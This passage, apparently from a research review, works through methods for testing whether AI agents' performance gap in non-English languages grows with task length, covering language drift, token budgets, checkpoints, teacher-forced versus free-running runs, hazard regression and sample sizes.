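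Language switching seems to build up over a conversation, but part of the rise could come from which conversations last longest. Only long conversations reach a twentieth turn, and the agent may switch languages from the start in those conversations. This is more plausible because the switching was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Following the same conversations from beginning to end would separate the two explanations.

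The drift also seems to do little harm to the task. Across 153 sets of runs, the share of turns in the right language explained about 1% of the variation in how consistently agents repeated their successes. That analysis doesn't cover the success rate itself, but comparing the two settings hints that drift has little effect there too. Average success fell by just one point when only the conversation was in another language, even though drift was more common there than in the fully translated setting, where success fell by eleven points.

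*BabelArena* helps explain why the drift may be harmless. English accounted for 91.2% of the switches in a sample of 2,000 runs with mixed languages. On one group of tasks, the switches mostly occurred in short remarks before a tool call, such as "Let me check the weather now". A user might find this odd or annoying, but the tool call that follows can still be correct.

A more serious drift affects the content. In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office tasks that mix languages within a single run, such as a task with instructions in Korean, log files in Chinese and procedures in English. They describe two recurring failures in the languages with low scores. In a comprehension error, the agent misreads a name or number in the source and never recovers. In a coordination error, the agent reads the source correctly, but its output drifts away from the source over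 many steps, even though each step looks plausible.

Coordination errors build up over a run, unlike comprehension errors, which do their harm when the agent reads. Li and colleagues link comprehension errors mainly to weaker models, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Russian tasks. They link coordination errors mainly to Claude Opus 4.7 in the OpenClaw harness, where it scored 0.23 out of 1 on Spanish tasks. The same model scored 0.59 on those tasks in a different harness, Hermes, which supports their view that it could read Spanish but had trouble keeping track of the work.

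The benchmark's tasks have no parallel versions in other languages, so it can't show that either kind of error is more common in one language than another. Some languages also have only a few tasks. One Russian task, a marketplace listing, had an average score of 0.04, and 24 of the 30 combinations of model and harness failed it. A task like that lowers the Russian average for nearly every agent, whether or not it is hard because it is in Russian. Li and colleagues also attribute particular low scores to the two kinds of error, but they don't count how many runs had each.

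### Earlier messages or the latest one

Logs show what happened before a failure, but not whether changing one part of the run would have prevented it. An experiment can test this by changing one part of the conversation and keeping the rest the same. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) describes such an experiment, though it compares speech with text and the models have no tools to call.

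The researchers used 354 conversations in ten languages. English speakers recorded the originals, and a program produced the speech in the other nine languages. Each conversation leads up to one reply that depends on earlier messages, for example because the user changed an order or gave an instruction that still applies. The model writes only that reply, which counts as a success if it meets every criterion.

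The experiment has four versions. The model hears all the user's messages, or it gets a transcript in place of the earlier messages, the latest message, or both. The transcripts come from the model being tested. The assistant's earlier replies are the same text in every version. The table shows average success across the ten languages, with the change from the all-speech version in brackets:

| | All speech | Earlier messages as text | Latest message as text | Both as text |
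|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 32.4% | 52.5% (+20.1) | 38.6% (+6.2) | 58.6% (+26.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 60.1% (+5.7) | 57.1% (+2.8) | 60.8% (+6.4) |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.2% | 60.1% (−0.2) | 60.1% (−0.1) | 58.8% (−1.4) |

In every language, replacing the earlier messages helped Muse-Spark and Gemini, the models that speech hurt most, more than replacing the latest message did. On the conversations with complete results, the difference was 13.6 points for Muse-Spark (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 17.1) and 3.0 points for Gemini (1.0 to 5.1). Qwen3.8, which did about as well with speech as with text, gained nothing from either change.

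This is closer to a causal test than reading logs is, because only the form of the earlier messages changes, while the conversation, the earlier replies and the criteria stay the same. If success rises, the form of those messages must have been part of the problem. The transcripts contain only what the model itself extracted from the audio. Muse-Spark could evidently transcribe many of the earlier messages well enough to use them, but used them less well when they were left as speech.

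In the same experiment, when Muse-Spark and Gemini received accurate transcripts of every message, their average scores across the other nine languages were within a point of their English scores. With speech, Muse-Spark's average fell about 8 points behind English and Gemini's about 6.5. The computer-generated voices probably don't explain this, since using them for English changed each model's score by less than a point, though they may be worse in other languages.

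The conversations have 5.2 user messages on average, so the first change replaces about four earlier messages and the second replaces only the latest. If the gain from the first change is divided evenly, Muse-Spark gains 4.8 points per earlier message and 6.2 for the latest, while Gemini gains 1.4 and 2.8. Gains may not add up this neatly, but the figures are consistent with a loss that is spread over all the messages and accumulates because the reply depends on several of them. They don't show that each earlier message does more harm than the latest one.

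The experiment also does not show whether one mistake leads to another, because the researchers supply the model's earlier replies, as in a teacher-forced test. If an agent misheard an order number at the second turn and then changed the wrong order, no transcript could fix that afterwards.

### Longer runs and fixed limits

Agents may also have to process more tokens to complete the same task in another language. On BabelArena's booking and ordering tasks, runs in low-resource languages had about as many turns as English runs but used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens, depending on the model. Much of the difference was there before the agent did anything, because the instructions, tool descriptions and first message took up 1.89 to 2.51 times as many tokens as in English.

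In successful runs on the benchmark's customer service tasks, low-resource languages used between 1.6 and 3.2 times as many input tokens as English, even when the runs had exactly the same number of turns and tool calls. The difference therefore isn't just a side effect of failing runs.

Most of the extra tool calls in the shopping runs came while the agent was first filling the cart, before it received the benchmark's prompt to check its work. Repeated product searches accounted for half to four-fifths of the extra calls. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.6 searches per run in English and 19.1 in low-resource languages. In one pair of runs, Qwen3.8 Max found the same four products with 25 tool calls in English and 201 in Telugu, after 126 searches that returned nothing.

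Extra tokens matter most when a run has a fixed limit. Suppose an agent's context window holds 131,000 tokens. An English run starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step, so it reaches the limit after 121 steps. If every text takes twice as many tokens in another language, the run starts with 20,000, adds 2,000 per step and reaches the limit after 55 steps. A 40-step task fits in both languages, but an 80-step task fits only in English, even if the agent would make every decision correctly in both.

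Plotted against task length, the gap would be zero up to 55 steps and then appear suddenly. In a benchmark with only a few task lengths, this could easily look like errors building up. Caciolai and colleagues avoided this false gap by rescoring the cut-off runs with a larger window.

A larger window doesn't help with limits on time or money. PolyWorkBench gives agents 30 minutes per task, and an agent that must write more tokens has less of that time left for the work. On BabelArena's booking and ordering tasks, output in low-resource languages was 1.15 to 1.66 times as long as in English. A company that sets the same budget per request for all its customers would therefore cut off some groups' runs earlier in the task than others'. Those customers would experience a real gap, but the remedy would be a larger budget or more compact text, neither of which would help an agent that misreads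 the request.

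## Designing a test of whether the gap grows with length

None of the agent studies described so far ran the same tasks at two lengths in two languages, the minimum needed to test whether the gap grows. Researchers running such a test have to choose a scale, build matching tasks of different lengths, translate them, record checkpoints, repeat the runs and compare each task with itself. This section uses 10-step and 40-step tasks in English and one other language as its example.

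### Choose the scale before collecting data

Because the gap in percentage points can widen and then narrow under a constant disadvantage, the test should use the logarithm of the ratio of success rates. For tasks of n steps, let

G(n) = ln(English success rate / other success rate)

Under the flat pattern, G(40) equals G(10). Under the straight line, G(40) is four times G(10), and under the upward curve, it is more than four times G(10). This gives two separate tests. If G(40) exceeds G(10), the later steps add to the disadvantage. If G(40) exceeds four times G(10), the later steps add more per step than the early ones did. "Grows" could mean either, so the researchers should write down which one they are testing.

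Choosing the scale after seeing the results is a common mistake, because two reasonable scales can give opposite answers. Zhao planned to test whether longer tasks hurt a model more on chains of dependent calculations than on independent ones. The loss was 5.9 percentage points larger for the chains but smaller in log-odds, because the model had solved 99.9% of the shorter independent tasks. Zhao had not planned how to interpret the results if the scales disagreed, and so reported the comparison as inconclusive.

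The longest tasks should still be ones that the agent often completes in English, because a language gap would narrow if the agent failed most tasks in both languages. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared two models on tasks lengthened level by level. In three of their four domains, the difference between the models narrowed substantially once both failed most tasks.

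The shortest tasks must be long enough for an early misreading to cause a failure. In the keyboard exchange, the run became unrecoverable only at step eight. If the short version had ended at step six, both groups would have passed it, and harm from misreading the opening request would have made the gap appear to grow with length.

### Make the short task the opening of the long one

Comparing existing short tasks with existing long ones doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that reasoning in languages with large or moderate amounts of training text was competitive with reasoning in English on a set of exam questions, but clearly worse on competition mathematics. Responses to the mathematics problems were two to four times as long, and the paper suggests that length explains the wider gap. But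 the mathematics problems are also harder, which could also explain it.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in a controlled way. It defines a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Buying headphones might take eight actions, and the task's length is still eight if an agent takes fifty. The researchers lengthen tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks or database filters, or by joining several tasks into one.

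Both methods have drawbacks for a language test. Inserting steps changes the middle of the task, so step eight of the short version may not match step eight of the long one. Joining tasks can keep the opening intact, but it adds sentences to the request, and those sentences could widen the gap by themselves.

In customer service, researchers can avoid both problems by revealing the task in stages. Suppose a customer asks for an exchange that takes ten steps. Once the agent has finished, the customer asks for a refund, then an address change, then a cancellation, each taking ten more steps. The agent receives each later request only after finishing the previous one, so the opening is the same at every length. The first ten steps of a 40-step run can therefore serve as a 10-step run, and researchers don't need separate short runs.

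The test measures different things depending on what the added steps contain. If they include new messages from the customer, the agent has new chances to misread, which could make the gap grow linearly with length. If they only involve work with English-language tools, the test shows whether an early misreading keeps causing problems without new input in the other language.

Results from staged tasks apply to conversations that unfold in stages. Laban and colleagues found that spreading one request over several messages lowered performance even in English. To study tasks that state everything at the start, researchers need separate short and long versions and have to check whether the shared opening is equally hard in both.

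### Cross every length with every language

Every task then needs four versions, one for each combination of language and length, and all four should pass the translation checks described earlier. A dialect test also needs a version that rewords the request in standard English, to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewording.

Two benchmarks outside agent work use this kind of design and reach different results. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) had models search for facts in long texts in 26 languages, at four lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 to 34 points as the texts got longer. *IFMTBench* (2026) gives models translation tasks with instructions in seven languages. The average gap in score between the best and worst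 instruction languages was 0.054 with one constraint to follow and 0.050 with several.

These benchmarks lengthen the text or the list of constraints, not a chain of dependent actions, so their results don't predict what happens in a long agent run. They do show that the gap can grow or shrink with length, and that a test has to vary both the language or dialect and the length to find out which.

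Researchers also have to decide whether "the same length" across languages means the same number of tokens or the same content. One Tamil document in the fact-finding study took 42,124 tokens with Google's Gemini and 103,990 with Alibaba's Qwen. The study's main results used the same number of tokens for every model, so languages that need more tokens got less text. For agents, equal content is usually more realistic, since customers want their order exchanged however many tokens it takes. Researchers who use equal content should record the token counts and set limits high enough that no language's runs end early.

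### Why final results by length are not enough

Completion rates alone don't show how many long runs had already failed by the halfway point. Suppose that 87% of runs complete a 24-step task and 40% complete a 48-step version. It could be that 87% of the long runs were still correct halfway, the same share as in the short task, and about 54% of those failed in the second half. The same completion rates could also occur if only 72% were correct halfway and 44% of those failed afterwards.

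Zhao proved that this problem is general. If success falls as tasks get longer, a single declining curve can always be drawn through the success rates. A model in which every long task begins exactly like the short one will then fit the data perfectly, even if the early steps of long tasks were much harder. Both cases give the same final results, so no statistical method can tell them apart from those results alone.

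Repeated runs can distinguish a hazard that changes during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but only if the first ten steps of a 20-step task are as easy as a 10-step task. If each task has its own constant hazard, attempting a 10-step task twice carries the same risk as attempting a 20-step task once. The share of 10-step tasks that an agent completes twice in a row should then equal its success rate on 20-step tasks. Both figures were 47% in the earlier example that mixed easy and hard tasks. If the hazard rises during each task, the success rate on 20-step tasks should be lower than the share of 10-step tasks completed twice in a row.

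Checkpoints let researchers test that condition. Zhao used a simple arithmetic task in which the model starts with a given number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, and adds the first entry in another. It then continues down the lists, reporting every result. The 48-step version began with the same 24 steps as the short version. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length.

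In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87.1%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (71.6%) when it continued to step 48. Accuracy on the steps shared by the shorter and longer tasks also fell in three further experiments, which used new problems. Qwen3-8B lost 14.0 and 12.8 points under two settings in one experiment, and 9.5 points in another. In the third, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, tested at lengths of 48 and 96 steps, lost 31.5 points.

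Most of the 9.5-point loss came from the longer lists in the prompt. With the number of requested results fixed at 24, doubling the length of the lists lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points, though it added only 144 tokens. Asking for all 48 results instead of 24 lowered the score by another 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. An extra instruction used in some versions of the prompt offset part of the loss. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered the score by 16.9 points, and asking for more results lowered it by 11.4.

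The checkpoints also showed where the loss occurred. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24, but in 13.4% when it continued. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rates returned to those of a short task.

A checkpoint can also show whether the hazard rises within a run, without a short version for comparison. If a task's hazard didn't rise on average, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was on average 49.5 points below that square, so the hazard must have risen for at least some problems.

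The experiment tested only two open models on one kind of arithmetic problem, with no tools or users, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the same mechanism could distort a language test. If a longer task adds more tokens in Hindi than in English, the Hindi runs may do worse from the first step. Without checkpoints, researchers would mistake this for errors that build up along the way.

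### What to record at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, researchers should record whether the work so far is correct and whether the run can still succeed. To test whether it can still succeed, they can save a copy of the environment and have a program carry out the rest of the reference solution from there. For example, an agent that has put the wrong keyboard in a draft order has made a mistake, but the run can still succeed until the agent uses up the only exchange allowed. A mistake that is present at one checkpoint and gone by the next has been repaired, so the same records would also give repair rates by language, which nobody seems to have measured.

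Researchers should place checkpoints at milestones chosen in advance, such as identifying the customer or completing the first exchange. They should not place one after every ten tool calls, because an agent may need many more searches to reach the same milestone in a low-resource language.

A misreading shows up in the environment only when the agent acts on it. To catch it earlier, researchers can copy the conversation right after the opening request and ask the agent in the copy to list what the customer wants. They would use a copy because asking in the original run might prompt the agent to reconsider.

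### Repeat the runs and compare each task with itself

Running every task several times in all four versions lets researchers compare it with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. Zhao's *sign-flip test* does this for two lengths:

1. For each problem, subtract the share of long runs that got the first 24 steps right from the share of short runs that did.
2. Average these differences over all problems.
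3. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus, and calculate the average again. Repeat this 20,000 times.
4. Count how often the random averages are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The test works because, if length had no effect, each problem's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. In the pilot, the difference was positive for 65 problems, zero for 18 and negative for 17. Fewer than one in 10,000 random averages were as large as the real one.

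The same test can compare two languages at one checkpoint. To test whether the gap grows, researchers need all four versions of each task: short and long, in each language. Suppose the agent runs each version eight times. It completes the short task eight times in English and seven times in the other language, and the long task six times in English and three times in the other language. The gap grows from one run in eight to three in eight, an increase of 25 percentage points. This increase replaces the difference in step 1.

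With four versions, the test is no longer exact. If there is already a gap on short tasks, increases and decreases of the same size may not be equally likely, even when the average increase is zero. The error should be small with a hundred or more tasks. G can't be calculated separately for each task, because many tasks will have no successes in one of the versions and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers can instead calculate G from all tasks together, then repeatedly draw a random sample of tasks with replacement, keeping all versions and runs of each task together, and recalculate G. The spread of the recalculated values gives a confidence interval.

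Treating eight runs of 100 tasks as 800 independent observations is a common error that makes the results look more certain than they are. Averages can also hide opposite effects, for example if some translated tasks get harder with length and others get easier. Zhao provides a second measure for this, based on squared differences, which needs at least two runs of each version.

### Compare runs with and without carried-over errors

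Most of these tests are *free-running*, meaning that the agent's earlier mistakes stay in its history. A teacher-forced test restores the correct history before each turn, so mistakes can't carry over. Running both kinds of test in each language shows how much of the gap comes from mistakes carrying over.

An advantage in teacher-forced tests may not appear in free-running ones. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shows an agent only the tools it is likely to need next. In teacher-forced tests on customer service tasks, the method raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in choosing tools from 57.2% to 61.9%. In free-running tests, the success rate on whole turns was 58.3% with the method and 58.2% without it, though the agent saw a larger share of the tools than in the teacher-forced comparison.

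Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, found a wider difference between single turns and whole conversations. Training four small models on customer support conversations raised their average success on single turns with a correct history from 28.5% to 47.7%. But when the models had to continue from their own replies, the best one completed only 8 of 77 workflows that required tools. Laskar and colleagues attribute the difference to early errors that affect later decisions.

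Their figures can be explained without errors carrying over. Even with a correct history, the best model got only 18.1% of tool calls exactly right, and the workflows needed about two calls each. If calls succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete about 2 of the 77 workflows. It completed 8 with the help of retries. A low free-running score is therefore evidence that errors carry over only if it is lower than the teacher-forced results predict.

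A language test should make this comparison separately for each language. For each task, researchers multiply the teacher-forced success rates of all the steps to predict the free-running success rate, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. If the actual rate falls short of the prediction by more in the other language than in English, carried-over errors are widening the gap. If the actual rate exceeds the prediction, the agent is probably repairing mistakes.

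Correct histories also give the agent examples to copy. In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), correcting models' earlier answers sometimes improved their later ones, but the models also quickly adopted the brief style of the corrections. In a language test, the correct history would include earlier tool calls with the right English values. These examples could help the agent more in Hindi than in English and hide part of the gap.

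### Swap part of the run

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing only part of a run. One option is to switch the user's language halfway, in each direction, and compare those runs with runs entirely in English and entirely in the other language. If runs that switch from the other language to English do as badly as those entirely in the other language, the first half causes the gap, and if runs that switch from English to the other language do as badly, the second half causes it.

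An agent may react badly to the switch itself, so the fairest comparison is between the two conversations that switch. The halves should also contain similar amounts of text, unlike the parts that the researchers swapped in *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?*

Another option is to change only the conversation history. *When History Lies* (2026) does this, keeping the current request, the tools and the correct action the same. Researchers could use this design to plant the same mistake, such as a wrong item in the basket, in an English conversation and its translation, then compare how often and how soon the agent corrects it. This would measure repair directly, without waiting for the agent to make comparable mistakes in both languages.

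A third option is to give the agent information that it would otherwise have to work out. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) did this in three simple games that a program could generate and solve: deleting items from a list, searching a tree of linked nodes, and crossing a grid with holes. At each turn, the program could suggest a good next move, describe the current state of the game, or replace the history with a short summary of that state.

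Replacing the history helped the smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but hurt the larger ones, with 14 and 32 billion. Replacing it helped most in the list game, where a wrong deletion can't be undone. In some settings, the agents chose a correct move on more than 60% of steps but completed almost no tasks, so average accuracy per step is a poor substitute for checkpoints.

In a language test, the program could supply a correct reading of the request, a correct plan or a summary of the work so far. If the correct reading closes the gap, the harm comes from the opening request. If only the summary closes it, the cause is more likely the accumulated history.

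Researchers have to give both language groups the same help. Otherwise, they may mistake a hint that helps everyone for a remedy for the language gap. They should also avoid tasks that the agent nearly always completes in English, because help can't raise that score much further and the gap will narrow for that reason alone. Rakhsha and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing models of different sizes on tasks of different lengths, so that all started from about the same success rate.

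### Estimate the hazard step by step

With results for every step or checkpoint, researchers can estimate directly whether the hazard ratio changes during a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) provides a template. Its agents played a version of the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward at any of 20 steps, which counted as failure, or wait for a larger one.

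The data consist of one row for each step of each run, up to the failure or the end. A run that fails at step seven has six rows marked "no failure" and one marked "failure". A logistic regression then estimates the chance of failure at each step. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated, for example, that agents told to act like a child had 8.65 times the odds of failure of those told to act like an adult. Their model assumes that this ratio is the same at every step, which is the very thing that a language test has to check. Adding a term that combines language and step removes the assumption:

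log-odds of failure at step t = α_t + β·L + γ·L·(t − 1)

L is 0 for English and 1 for the other language. The value α_t is the baseline risk at step t, β is the other language's extra risk at the first step, and γ is how much that extra risk changes with each further step. When failures are rare, e^β is approximately the hazard ratio at the first step. If that ratio is 1.5 and γ is 0.02, the ratio rises to about 3.3 by step 40.

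If β is positive and γ is zero, the disadvantage is constant and the plot of G is a straight line. If γ is positive, the disadvantage grows. The flat pattern doesn't fit this equation well because all the extra risk comes from the opening request. Researchers should add a separate term for the steps before the first checkpoint, or the regression may show a disadvantage that gradually declines.

The regression also needs a term for each task's difficulty. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the other group had twice the hazard on every task at every step. Someone who ignored the tasks and compared the groups' overall hazards would get these ratios instead:

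| Steps | Apparent hazard ratio | True hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 11–20 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 21–40 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 41–80 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The disadvantage appears to shrink and then grow because the disadvantaged group's runs of hard tasks fail sooner. For a while, its remaining runs are mostly of easy tasks, while the reference group still has more hard ones left. Running each task several times in both languages lets researchers estimate the tasks' difficulty and correct for this.

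The regression can treat runs that reach a time or token limit as unfinished and use only the steps they completed. This is safe only if the cut-off had nothing to do with how well the run was going, but runs that hit a limit have often been going badly.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right in English and 98.5% in the other language:

| | 10 steps | 40 steps |
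|---|---|---|
| English | 90.4% | 66.9% |
| Other language | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Gap in points | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The gap grows by 7.8 points. If every run is independent and there are n runs in each of the four cells, the variance of the measured increase is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cells, divided by n, where p is the cell's success rate. That comes to 0.676/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which requires

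n = 2.8² × 0.676 / 0.078² ≈ 870 runs per cell

Caciolai and colleagues had 160 scenarios for each combination of language and kind of task. With 160 independent runs per cell, the chance of detecting the increase would be only about 22%.

Testing whether G(40) exceeds G(10) takes about 540 runs per cell, fewer than the test in percentage points needs. The flat pattern predicts that the gap in points will shrink, so a growing gap is stronger evidence against it than the change in points alone suggests. Showing that G(40) is more than four times G(10) is much harder, and would take about 1,150 runs per cell even if the gap at 40 steps were 22 points instead of 12.

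Using the same tasks in all four cells reduces these numbers. Suppose that half the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, roughly what Claude's results on BabelArena imply. Suppose also that the growth of the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. To detect the 7.8-point increase, researchers would need about this many tasks per cell:

| Runs of each task in each cell | Different tasks in every cell | Same tasks in every cell |
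|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 470 |
| 3 | 580 | 170 |
| 8 | 490 | 80 |

Repeating runs helps little if each cell has different tasks, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in which cell. If every cell uses the same tasks, running each task eight times cuts the number of tasks needed by more than four-fifths. The total number of runs rises from about 1,900 to 2,700, but this design may still cost less because people have to write, translate and check every task.

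Caciolai and colleagues' benchmark has 160 scenarios with three runs each. By this estimate, that would be almost enough if every scenario existed at two lengths, giving a 77% chance of detecting the increase, but the benchmark has no versions of different lengths.

Staged tasks need even fewer runs because each 40-step run also supplies a 10-step result. About 510 long runs per language (1,020 in total) are enough even if all runs are independent, compared with roughly 3,500 in total when each of the four cells has its own runs. Checkpoints can also show whether the disadvantage itself changes during a run. If all tasks are equally hard, detecting a hazard ratio that doubles between the first 20 steps and the last 20 takes roughly 350 runs per language. Detecting one that rises by half takes about 1,000 per language.

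### What the possible results would mean

| Result | Pattern it supports |
|---|---|
| G(40) equals G(10), both are above zero, and the hazard ratio is about 1 after the first checkpoint | Flat |
| G(40) is about four times G(10), and the hazard ratio stays at the same level above 1 | Straight line |
| G(40) is between one and four times G(10), and the hazard ratio is highest before the first checkpoint, then steady above 1 | Flat and straight line combined |
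| G(40) is more than four times G(10), and the hazard ratio rises during runs of the same tasks | Upward curve |
| The hazard ratio rises in free-running tests but stays steady in teacher-forced ones | Upward curve, probably because mistakes carry over |
| G(40) is more than four times G(10), but the other group already does worse on the first ten steps when the task is longer | None yet, because the longer input may cause the harm |
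| The confidence interval for G(40) includes both G(10) and four times G(10) | None, because there are too few runs to tell a flat pattern from a straight line |
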